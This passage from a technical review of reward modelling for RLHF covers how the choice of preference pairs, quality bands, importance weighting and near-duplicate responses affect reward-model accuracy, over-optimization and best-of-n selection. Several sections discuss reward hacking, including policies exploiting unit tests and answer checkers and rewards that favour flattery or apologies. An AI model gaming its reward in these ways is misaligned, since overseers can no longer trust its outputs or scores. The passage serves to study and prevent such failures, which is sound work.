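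Bai and colleagues name three possible reasons: differences between good responses may be subtler, the data contain fewer very good responses, and two good responses tend to have close scores. A shortage of data is an unlikely reason for the drop from 74% to 70%, because the best-of-n source supplied more comparisons than the early model. Closer scores alone could explain the whole drop. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect reward model agrees with raters only as often as they prefer the better response, which is 74% of the time when the scores differ by 1.05 and 67% when they differ by 0.71. If the typical gap shrank by a third, accuracy would fall by at least this much without any error in the scores.

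Another of their experiments is better evidence that coverage matters. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the early model and another on the same number drawn equally from the three sources, then trained a policy against each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. The mixture contained more pairs of good responses, but it was also more varied and closer to what the policies would write, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better coverage of the top of the range.

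In the same project, crowdworkers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke harmful replies, chose the more harmful of two, and continued the conversation from there. After the first turn, the data therefore had few examples from the top of the quality range, such as sophisticated answers to harmful requests. The policy learned to refuse, but not to explain what was wrong with the request or talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the collection procedure and recommended having crowdworkers choose the best response instead.

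Label noise is easy to find in preference data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports scores from several reward models for the training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. In about 25% of pairs, the average score was higher for the response that the rater had rejected, and in many others the two responses had nearly equal average scores. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but if the better response wins 75% of the time, a quarter of honest labels will also go against it.

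Reward models for speech quality also make more errors on close pairs. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorts pairs by the difference between their human ratings. Even the best model got at least 40% of the closest pairs wrong, and errors became much rarer as the difference grew. But this finding concerns the difference in ratings, and two poor recordings can be as close as two excellent ones. Noise affects the top more than the bottom only if good items are closer together than poor ones.

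### Ordering two good responses through a poor one

If the data contain no direct comparisons between good responses, the model has to infer their order from how each does against poor ones. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how fragile that inference is. Suppose response A beats a poor response C 99% of the time, and B beats C 98% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should beat B 67% of the time. Now let training error change only A's win rate against C:

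| Fitted chance that A beats C | Fitted chance that B beats C | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 98% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 99.5% |

Xu and Kankanhalli give 96% for the last entry, but their formula yields 99.5%. They prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as win probabilities approach 0 or 1. This holds for any preference model in which the win probability is a smooth, increasing and symmetric function of the score difference, so replacing the logistic curve with another of this kind wouldn't remove the sensitivity.

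Raters would have to compare A with C and B with C about 1,200 times each for the estimated gap between A and B to be two standard errors from zero. About 37 direct comparisons of A with B would be enough. A reward model can reduce both numbers by sharing features across prompts, but only if the features that separate good responses from poor ones also separate excellent responses from good ones.

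Saturation makes lopsided pairs even less useful, because pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the scores. If a reliable judge picked every winner, further training on these pairs widens the gap between good and poor items without settling the order among the good ones. This would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that the most extreme pairs had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best policies. However, they tested DPO, and no published experiment appears to measure how saturation affects a reward model's accuracy at either end of the quality range.

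### Pairs that look alike to the model

The size of an update also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, show that

size of update ≤ k × (probability given to the wrong outcome) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where h₁ and h₂ are the network's last internal states for the two responses and k depends on the network. For the final layer, which turns the internal state into a score, the relation is exact with k = 1.

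Suppose the model orders one pair incorrectly by 1 point, and the pair's two internal states are 0.1 apart. It orders another pair correctly by 1 point, with states 1 apart. The update to the final layer is 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073 for the incorrect pair and 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 for the correct one, so the correctly ordered pair changes the layer almost four times as much.

Xie and colleagues measured gradients on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. Reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and the same program with one logical error, had the closest representations and the weakest gradients. Safety pairs, which often contain a refusal and a compliant answer, had representations that were much farther apart.

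The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance. The weight doesn't depend on which response won, so it affects the best fit in the same way as comparing pairs with small distances more often. In tests with two base models and two sets of 80,000 training pairs, NormBT consistently improved reward models, with gains of over 5% on reasoning.

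The distance between two answers' representations is different from the difference in their quality. Two excellent essays can have very different representations, while a correct proof and a worthless one may differ by a single sign and so have similar representations. Small representation distances will hurt accuracy at the top of the quality range mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where one detail often separates the best answer from a failure.

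### Missing tests by quality band

A direct test would be to train the same reward model separately on random, best-against-random and best-against-worst pairs, then measure each version's accuracy on pairs within the top tenth and pairs within the bottom tenth by quality. The quality gaps would need to be equal in both groups. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this, or even to report the accuracy of ordinary pairwise-trained reward models by quality band.

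On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a leading reward model ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly, while the best result for picking the best of four responses was 49.27%. The second task is harder because the best response has to beat three others. A model with 70% accuracy on each comparison and independent errors would succeed only 34% of the time, so the 49% is not evidence of unusually poor judgement among good responses.

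*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests its reward model on 100 responses that experts considered clearly good and 100 they considered clearly bad. On a scale from 1 to 9, the model generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5. This measures whether a model can separate the extremes, which is what it would learn from best-against-worst pairs, but not whether it can order responses within either group.

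### What errors at the top cost

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much ordering errors matter in reinforcement learning. Their theorem assumes that the true quality of the starting policy's responses to each prompt is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The reward model gives a response of quality q the score f(q), and these scores also have a uniform distribution, so the model can rearrange the responses but can't stretch or compress the scale. Training reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective with penalty τ. The trained policy's average quality is then

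∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/τ) du / [τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)]

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the response with score u. The KL divergence from the starting policy is the same for every f. At τ = 0.1, the policy moves about as far as best-of-9 sampling would take it, and at τ = 0.01 about as far as best-of-99.

The factor e^(u/τ) gives far more weight to responses with high scores. The formula gives these averages:

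| Error in the reward model's ordering | Average quality at τ = 0.1 | Average quality at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top tenth reversed | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Bottom tenth reversed | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Everything below the top tenth reversed | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Worst 1% placed above everything else | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Reversing the order of the bottom tenth of responses lowers average quality by about a millionth of a point at τ = 0.1 and by less at τ = 0.01. Reversing the top tenth lowers it eight times as much at τ = 0.01 as at τ = 0.1. This loss is limited because the highest-scoring response is still at the 90th percentile. As τ decreases, average quality rises to about 0.925 and then falls to 0.90.

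Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. They also conclude that ordering the best responses correctly is enough to guide training, but this holds only under strong optimization. At τ = 0.1, 37% of the trained policy's responses still come from outside the top tenth, so the order of those lower-ranked responses matters a lot.

The last row also suggests a qualification to the first claim. Placing a few terrible responses at the top does far more damage than scrambling the good ones. A response is at the top if the reward model scores it highly, whatever its true quality. Comparing the terrible responses with good ones would reveal this error, but comparing excellent responses with each other would not.

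The theorem's assumptions exclude some common problems. It assumes that scores keep the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the compressed spacing at the top that best-of-several pairs can produce. It also assumes that a score depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover cases where one of two equally good responses scores higher for its length or bold headings.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed the training process itself. In their simplest case, where responses share no features, the policy's internal score for a response changes at the rate

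probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training makes a response with a below-average reward less likely, so it usually doesn't matter whether the reward model scores it slightly below average or at the very bottom. But if the reward model wrongly scores an excellent response below average, the policy may never learn to produce it. Overrating a common but poor response can slow training even if the best response still scores higher, because the policy shifts towards the common one first. For the same reason, underrating a mediocre response can speed up training.

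Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the standard accuracy measure so that it ignores errors on pairs in which the loser scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted how much the policy improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The location of errors therefore seems to explain only part of a reward model's usefulness.

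### Rubrics refined on excellent responses

To test their argument, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it using pairs of responses, either "good" ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse set, 16 leading models supplied the responses.

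In one medical example, two great responses both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a requirement that responses mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

The accuracy test used 1,000 prompts, with high-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from its weaker base version. The researchers also trained the base version with each rubric as the reward. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' responses with Qwen3-8B's.

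| Rubric | Accuracy on high-reward pairs | Accuracy on low-reward pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

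Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy of 40.3% doesn't mean the initial rubrics were worse than guessing. A rubric that tied on 30% of pairs and ordered 57% of the rest correctly would score about 40%. Ties are probably more common among strong responses, which meet most of the criteria.

Ties can still lower the expected quality of the selected response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four responses whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the expected quality of the selected response is about 0.74. Ranking them in reverse order would be worse, because the judge would select the response at 0.68.

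Refining the rubrics on pairs of great responses improved accuracy mostly where Zhang and colleagues expected, and the policies trained on those rubrics also improved. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the refined, diverse rubrics held their gains much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

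To build a rubric, GPT-4.1 reads two responses and writes a reason to prefer one, and the verifier can judge responses by that reason alone. A pairwise-trained reward model, such as a Bradley-Terry model, is instead trained only on which response won, so it can learn to reward any difference between the two.

Zhang and colleagues tried the same idea with a Bradley-Terry reward model and had little success. They trained it on 5,000 health-related pairs from the policy's own base model, on 5,000 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or on both.

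| Training pairs | Win rate of the trained policy | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy's base model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on excellent responses from another model instead of the policy's own made the policy worse. Training it on both raised the win rate but not the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly. They acknowledge that other teams have trained good reward models on such responses, using up to 20 million samples.

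Bai and colleagues had more success with better responses, perhaps because those responses came from improved versions of the model they were training. Two excellent responses from an unrelated model may differ in ways that never arise in the responses of the model being trained.

### How much over-optimization comes from the choice of pairs?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made over-optimization a standard subject of experiment. In its setup, a large "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses in place of human raters. The developer trains a smaller reward model on those labels, then optimizes against it. The smaller model's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recounts that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem,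 which suggests that limited capacity and sparse labels contribute to it.

The best evidence for the role of the pair distribution comes from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). The labelled pairs come from the starting policy, but training moves the policy towards other responses, and a misspecified reward model trained on those pairs no longer fits these responses as well as it could. Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrained the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose responses the policy had become more likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write each response in a pair, that pair gets nine times the weight.

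The reweighting produced better policies than standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task. Since it added no labels or responses, the improvement suggests that the original mix of pairs caused part of the problem, though it doesn't show how much.

Over-optimization also occurs without preference data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes policies that exploit unit tests and answer checkers. It attributes such failures to the reduction of complex goals to a single score, strong optimization, and the way policy and evaluator adapt to each other. Better pairs could reduce some of the errors that a policy can exploit, but if all raters preferred flattery, the reward model would still learn to favour it.

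Individual cases are often hard to attribute to a single cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The model could have learned this from pairs in which the better answers happened to include apologies, or from raters who liked apologies. More varied pairs would help only if the cause was the choice of pairs.

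In best-of-n sampling, the tail of the score distribution decides the outcome. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the selected response as

∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at score quantile u. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Quality can fall with larger N only if Q turns downwards somewhere, meaning that higher scores go with worse responses.

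Whether the quality of the highest-scoring response eventually falls as more responses are sampled depends on the reward model's errors. If every response's score has independent Gaussian noise of the same size, drawing more samples never lowers its average quality. If the noise has heavy tails, extreme scores eventually contain no information about quality, and the selected response is on average no better than a random one. If the noise is Gaussian but largest for poor responses, the selected response can be worse on average than a random one. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

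*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this effect as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect responses. For example, suppose correct and incorrect responses are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. Correct responses score higher on average, but 94% of the responses that score above 4 are incorrect.

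Such failures seem to be uncommon at the sample sizes people use. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of learned reward models and tasks with 32 responses per prompt, and the few tail failures they found were all in code generation. Their measure of tail accuracy was about as good as ordinary rank accuracy at predicting where limiting N would help. This weakens the case for treating the top as a separate problem, at least for best-of-N on tasks with checkable answers.

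Reinforcement learning can also work without the reward overstating accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge to reward a small policy for 100 training steps and checked all 25,600 responses against an answer key. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. The policy might have found more to exploit in a longer run.

Training length matters most for errors on rare responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the least acceptable of three outputs has the highest reward but appears only 2% of the time at first. If the other two have equal rewards, the optimal policy produces the bad output half the time when its reward exceeds theirs by 3.9 times the penalty τ. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have little effect, but only within a fixed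 training time. The longer the training, the rarer the responses must be. A pair distribution that omits rare responses is therefore safer for a short, cautious run than for a long one.

### The case for the bottom

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* is about average quality, which rare harmful outputs hardly affect. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is dangerous, and an accurate reward model would place these around the 5th percentile. At τ = 0.1, training with that model would reduce them to about 0.75 per million. If the reward model placed them at the median instead, about 67 per million would remain, 90 times as many. Average quality would change by less than 0.0001, but a service that writes 100 million responses a day would produce about 6,700 dangerous ones instead of 75.

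A rising success rate can hide a failure that is also becoming more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards that a learned model, Robometer, computed from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, training raised success without significantly increasing wrong-drawer failures.

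Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this weakness because wrong-drawer failures made up about a sixth of all failures and the rest were easy to recognize. A preference dataset full of obviously bad losing examples would hide a weakness in the same way, although the Robometer result isn't itself evidence about pair choice.

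Reward models can get the order of harmful responses badly wrong. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness comparisons, the models did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons. A helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one, so leaving out harmlessness comparisons led to a reversed order. In Pukdee and colleagues' safety experiment, accuracy improved when the pool contained more low-scoring responses, which also suggests that it matters to cover the bottom of the quality range.

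A response that is poor by overall standards can still be among the best a policy produces for a particular prompt. If a policy answers a dangerous request with 90% harmful responses and 10% clumsy refusals, the clumsy refusals are its top tenth. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both depend on the reward model ranking those refusals above the harmful responses, although raters might consider every response poor. A dataset that includes only polished responses would do little to train the reward model to make this distinction.

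A filter compares each response with a fixed cut-off, but ordinary pairwise comparisons don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses this by giving labellers an outside option, which they can choose when no response is acceptable. A positive score then means that people on average prefer the response to the outside option. The most useful comparisons for a filter are between responses just above and just below zero. Ordering two appalling responses or two excellent ones adds little.

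## Checking for distortion from the choice of pairs and correcting it

Suppose a developer has a language model write four responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A judge model picks the best and worst response to each prompt, and human raters then say which of the two they prefer. The raters' verdicts don't affect which pairs are chosen, so the choice is label-independent. The developer wants to know whether these pairs are suitable for training a reward model that will pick the best of eight responses to a new prompt. The following five checks, run in order, can expose a distortion and help find its cause.

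| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tabulate the training pairs beside the target pairs | A kind of pair is common in use but rare in the data | Poor coverage |
| 2. Measure accuracy by quality band on fresh pairs | Accuracy is low in a band where raters agree with one another | Poor coverage, or a shortcut such as length |
| 3. Refit with different weights on the pairs | Many more target pairs change order than after a refit on resampled data | Misspecification |
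| 4. Measure connectivity to the target pairs | It is far lower than for a sample of target pairs of the same size | A combination of features that the labels barely constrain |
| 5. Test the model in its use | Selected responses are no better than random ones, or get worse with more candidates | Overrated responses of a kind missing from the data |

### Comparing the training pairs with the target pairs

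The developer first sorts the responses into quality bands by the judge's scores, because a single rater's label is weak evidence of a response's quality. The next step is to count how often each combination of bands occurs. The target pairs match the best of eight responses with each of the other seven. With three equal bands and a judge that makes no mistakes, the expected shares are:

| Bands of the two responses | Share of training pairs | Share of target pairs | Target share ÷ training share |
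|---|---|---|---|
| Top and top | 1.2% | 24% | 20 |
| Top and middle | 17% | 36% | 2.1 |
| Top and bottom | 62% | 36% | 0.58 |
| Middle and middle | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| Middle and bottom | 17% | 2.2% | 0.13 |
| Bottom and bottom | 1.2% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

Almost a quarter of the target pairs consist of two top-band responses, but the training data contain only about 123 such pairs. The data also contain over 1,700 pairs of middle and bottom responses, which best-of-eight selection rarely has to order.

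A similar count by source shows whether one system's responses nearly always win, and whether the data include any pairs in which both responses come from the same system. If there are no such pairs, the reward model may have learned to recognize the system. Counting how often the longer response wins within each combination of sources checks for an effect of length. A high rate doesn't prove a fault, since raters may prefer longer answers, but it is a reason to test the model's accuracy on pairs in which raters preferred the shorter response.

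### Accuracy on fresh pairs

Holding back a tenth of the training pairs gives 1,000 test pairs, of which about 12 compare two top-band responses. Suppose the reward model correctly orders 92% of pairs that compare a top-band response with a bottom-band one, 75% of pairs from neighbouring bands and 55% of pairs within a band. Its accuracy will be 85% on the held-back pairs but 76% on the target pairs.

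Luo and colleagues studied a robot reward model that could hardly tell a success from a failure involving the wrong drawer. Easy pairs hid this weakness in the same way.

To avoid this, the developer can sample eight responses from the language model for each of a set of new prompts and send raters about 500 pairs for each combination of bands that matters. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of two percentage points.

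Low accuracy in a band may only mean that raters disagree about it, so a second rater should label the same pairs. If two randomly chosen raters agree on a share A of the pairs, even a perfect reward model will agree with a rater at most

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

of the time. At A = 61%, this limit is about 73%. A model with 72% accuracy in that band has almost nothing left to learn there, but a model with 60% has a real fault. If the band has few training pairs, the fault is probably poor coverage. If it has many, the model may be relying on a shortcut, or its features may not capture what the raters care about.

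Once reinforcement learning begins, the fresh pairs should come from the current policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that over-optimization is hard to detect without labelled validation data from the region the policy is exploring. It suggests that the KL divergence from the starting policy and disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, neither of which needs labels, might help.

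### Refitting with different weights

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training pair by

weight = share of the target pairs / share of the training pairs

which gives the weighted data the mix of pairs found in use. Chatbot Arena weights its votes in much the same way. If {a, b} makes up four of every six comparisons in the earlier example with three responses, and the target is equal sampling, the weights are 0.5 for {a, b} and 2 for each of the other two pairs, which puts b back in first place.

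The cost is precision, because a few heavily weighted labels now have a large influence on the fit. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Of 1,000 labels in the three-response example, about 667 have a weight of 0.5 and 333 have a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,500, so the weighted labels are about as informative as 667 equally weighted ones (1,000²/1,500). This is only a rule of thumb. If the Bradley-Terry model fits and the three responses are nearly equal in quality, weighting raises the variance of the estimated gap between a and b by 50%, but raises the variance of each of the other two gaps by only 5%. In the best-of-eight example, the 10,000 weighted labels are only about as informative as 1,700 equally weighted ones,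 because the 123 pairs of top-band responses account for 24% of the total weight.

Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 flattens the weights, which recovers some of the precision but leaves some of the distortion. With square roots, the 1,000 labels give as much precision as 889 equally weighted labels, but {a, b} still counts twice as much as each other pair. That ratio is above 1.5, the threshold at which the order flips, so a stays first.

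For the third check, the developer refits the reward model with the weights and counts how many target pairs change order. This takes little compute if only a linear layer on frozen features is refitted. Some pairs will change order through noise alone, so the count needs a baseline. A fair baseline is the count after refitting without weights on random subsets of the training pairs, each about as large as the effective sample size, which is 1,700 pairs here. If the developer used the full 10,000 pairs instead, they would mistake a loss of precision for an effect of the weights.

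If the weighted refit reverses many more pairs than the other refit, the model is probably misspecified, and the developer has to decide which pairs matter most or switch to a preference model, as in Nash learning. If both refits reverse many pairs, the labels are too few or too poorly connected to settle the order. If both reverse few, the choice of weights makes little difference to the order, but the scores may still be wrong. For example, if the better answer in every training pair is the one with bold headings, the model will overvalue headings under any weighting.

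### Connectivity to the target pairs

The fourth check looks for that kind of blind spot. In an appendix, Pukdee and colleagues extend connectivity to any set of target pairs, including ones as lopsided as those in best-of-eight selection. For a reward model that is linear in its features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of

T^(−1/2) D T^(−1/2)

where D is the average of zzᵀ over the training pairs, T is the same average over the target pairs, and z is the difference between the two responses' features. This eigenvalue is the smallest possible ratio of the average squared score gap on the training pairs to that on the target pairs, over all ways of weighting the features. If the two sets of pairs have the same distribution, the ratio is 1.

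Suppose the features are quality and bold headings, and the two vary independently and equally across the target pairs. If the better answer in every training pair is one point higher in quality and is the only one with headings, connectivity is zero. The corresponding eigenvector gives quality and headings equal and opposite weights, so the training set lacks comparisons between a better answer without headings and a worse one with them. Replacing 5% of the training pairs with pairs that differ only in quality raises connectivity to 0.025. In a real feature space the eigenvector is harder to interpret, but the developer can find the target pairs that differ most along it and send those to raters.

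Pukdee and colleagues used this calculation when they compared four public datasets. Neither connectivity nor margin alone predicted accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. SHP ranked above UltraFeedback by connectivity, but UltraFeedback gave the most accurate model. HH-RLHF ranked second and SHP last by margin, but SHP came second in accuracy and HH-RLHF last.

Connectivity and margin both matter because a reward model reverses a pair when its error in the score gap is larger than the true gap. Connectivity limits the error, and the margin is the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues isolated the effect of the margin on synthetic data by spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order. When labels were few, accuracy rose substantially, mostly on the pairs that had been closest together. Developers can't repeat this with real data because the true scores are unknown. They also can't rely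 on a large learned margin, which may only mean that the labels contained few upsets.

Absolute connectivity values are also hard to interpret. UltraFeedback's training pairs reach only 0.0009 against its own test pairs, although a perfect match would give 1. This is probably because the smallest of several thousand eigenvalues corresponds to whichever direction a finite sample happens to cover worst. It makes more sense to compare datasets of equal size, or to compare the training data with an equally large sample of target pairs, than to look for a fixed threshold.

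For neural networks there is no simple formula, so Pukdee and colleagues used gradient descent to search for two score functions that minimise the ratio. Repeated searches agreed within about 10% for moderate pair distributions but varied by as much as 96% for the most extreme one, where connectivity was close to zero. The linear calculation is a useful shortcut because a richer class of models that includes the linear ones can't have higher connectivity. If the linear result is poor, the result for the richer class will be too, although it can also be poor when the linear result is good.

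### Testing the model in its use

The last check is for best-of-n selection. The developer generates 64 responses to each of several hundred new prompts and finds the one the reward model scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Raters then compare each selected response with a random response to the same prompt. If the win rate rises from 4 to 16 candidates and falls at 64, the larger pools contain responses that the reward model overrates. The developer should inspect the selected responses and have raters compare them with ordinary good responses.

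For reinforcement learning, a calculation on the starting policy's responses can replace some of the trial runs. Weighting a sample of responses by e^(r/τ), as the penalised objective does, predicts how common each kind will become. Here is an example with three kinds:

| Kind of response | Reward | Share at the start | At τ = 1 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 30% | 61% | 78% | 92% |
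| Polished but wrong | 1.5 | 20% | 25% | 19% | 8% |
| Plainly poor | 0 | 50% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

The reward model always scores correct responses above polished wrong ones. Mild optimization still makes polished wrong responses more common, because they replace plainly poor ones.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in robots. They used this calculation to derive the rule that a kind of failure becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the behaviour it can replace. They tested the rule on a task in which a robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they used the rule to identify one of three arrangements of the cubes as vulnerable. Training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. The rule's predictions held in all nine of their studies.

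A robot that can open only a few drawers can fail in only a few ways, but a developer of language models has to guess which kinds of response to count. The calculation also can't predict anything about responses missing from the sample. Before a long optimization run, developers still need to do a short one and have raters compare outputs from several of its checkpoints.

If the model passes the first four checks but fails this one, the problem probably comes from responses that were missing from both the training pairs and the fresh test pairs.

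### What weighting can't fix

Weighting only changes how much each pair already in the dataset counts. In the best-of-eight example, only about one of the 10,000 training pairs would compare two responses from the top tenth. To give such pairs the share they would have under random sampling, that one label would need a weight of 100, so a careless mistake in it would count 100 times.

Weighting can't undo a label-dependent choice of pairs unless the developer knows the selection rule. If a pipeline discarded half of B's wins over A, leaving 60 wins for A and 20 for B, doubling the weight of B's remaining wins restores the original 60 to 40. The log-probability correction for popular negatives similarly works because the trainer knows how often the sampler draws each item. But if the judge's choice had also served as the label in the best-of-four data, the judge's favourite would have won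 every pair, leaving no upsets to give extra weight to.

The effect of the weights can also fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained deep networks on weighted data and found that the weights mattered early on. Their effect then shrank with each pass through the data, as long as the network could fit all the training labels. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) offers a theory of why this happens.

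The shape of the pairwise loss gives a simple version of the explanation. When the winner leads by a large gap d, the loss is close to e^(−d), and a weight of w changes it to

w × e^(−d) = e^(−(d − log w))

A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as reducing the pair's lead by log 4, or about 1.4 points. That reduction matters when typical gaps are around 2, but it hardly matters if the network has fitted every label and kept pushing the scores apart until the gaps are around 50.

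Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, and batch normalization each restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout did not. They also point out that nobody has a principled way to choose the amount of regularization that produces the intended weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) discusses early stopping as another way to preserve the effect.

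These results come from classifiers, but a reward model trained on pairs is also a classifier, since it predicts which response wins. In most preference datasets each response appears only once, so a large network could memorize every label. Training for a single pass through the data, as is common, probably prevents most of this memorization. A developer who trains for longer should confirm that the weights still had an effect before treating a lack of reversals in the third check as reassuring.

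### Near-duplicate responses

Weights based on quality bands don't correct for duplicates within a band, and extra copies of one response can change how the others rank. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If a response counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself, a has an average win rate of 0.53 and b has 0.50, so a ranks first. Adding an exact copy of c lowers a's average to 0.51 and raises b's to 0.53, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. The fitted scores have the same order as these averages, so b now ranks first, although the copy added no information about preferences.

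Reworded copies of a response are harder to merge than exact copies, so Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. For example, suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The two at opposite corners get weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them gets 0.25. If someone adds a near-copy 0.1 away from one of the opposite corners, the copy and the original together get 0.42, and the other two weights barely change.

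With these weights, responses are ranked by their weighted average win rates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy changes the scores only slightly if each annotator values similar responses similarly and the data reflect the true win rate of every pair.

A test of the method used descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator with different tastes in food, art and romance. Each description focused on one of these topics. A second dataset added restaurants as a fourth topic, which nearly duplicated food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second, while the weighted model's average scores for the three original topics stayed roughly the same across the two datasets.

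Procaccia and colleagues designed the experiment to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is. The weights also depend on which space of responses the developer chooses. In the experiment, this was a cube in a space of up to 1,500 dimensions, and most points in it don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris. A second, narrower space also gave stable results. For typical preference data, where each response has a single label, Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar responses into clusters.

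Whether to reduce the weight of duplicates depends on the target pairs. If the duplicates exist because someone submitted the same answer many times, reducing their weight makes sense. If the policy writes that answer in half of its responses, comparisons with it are half of the comparisons the reward model will be used for, and the unweighted data already have the right mix.

### Comparisons added by an adversary

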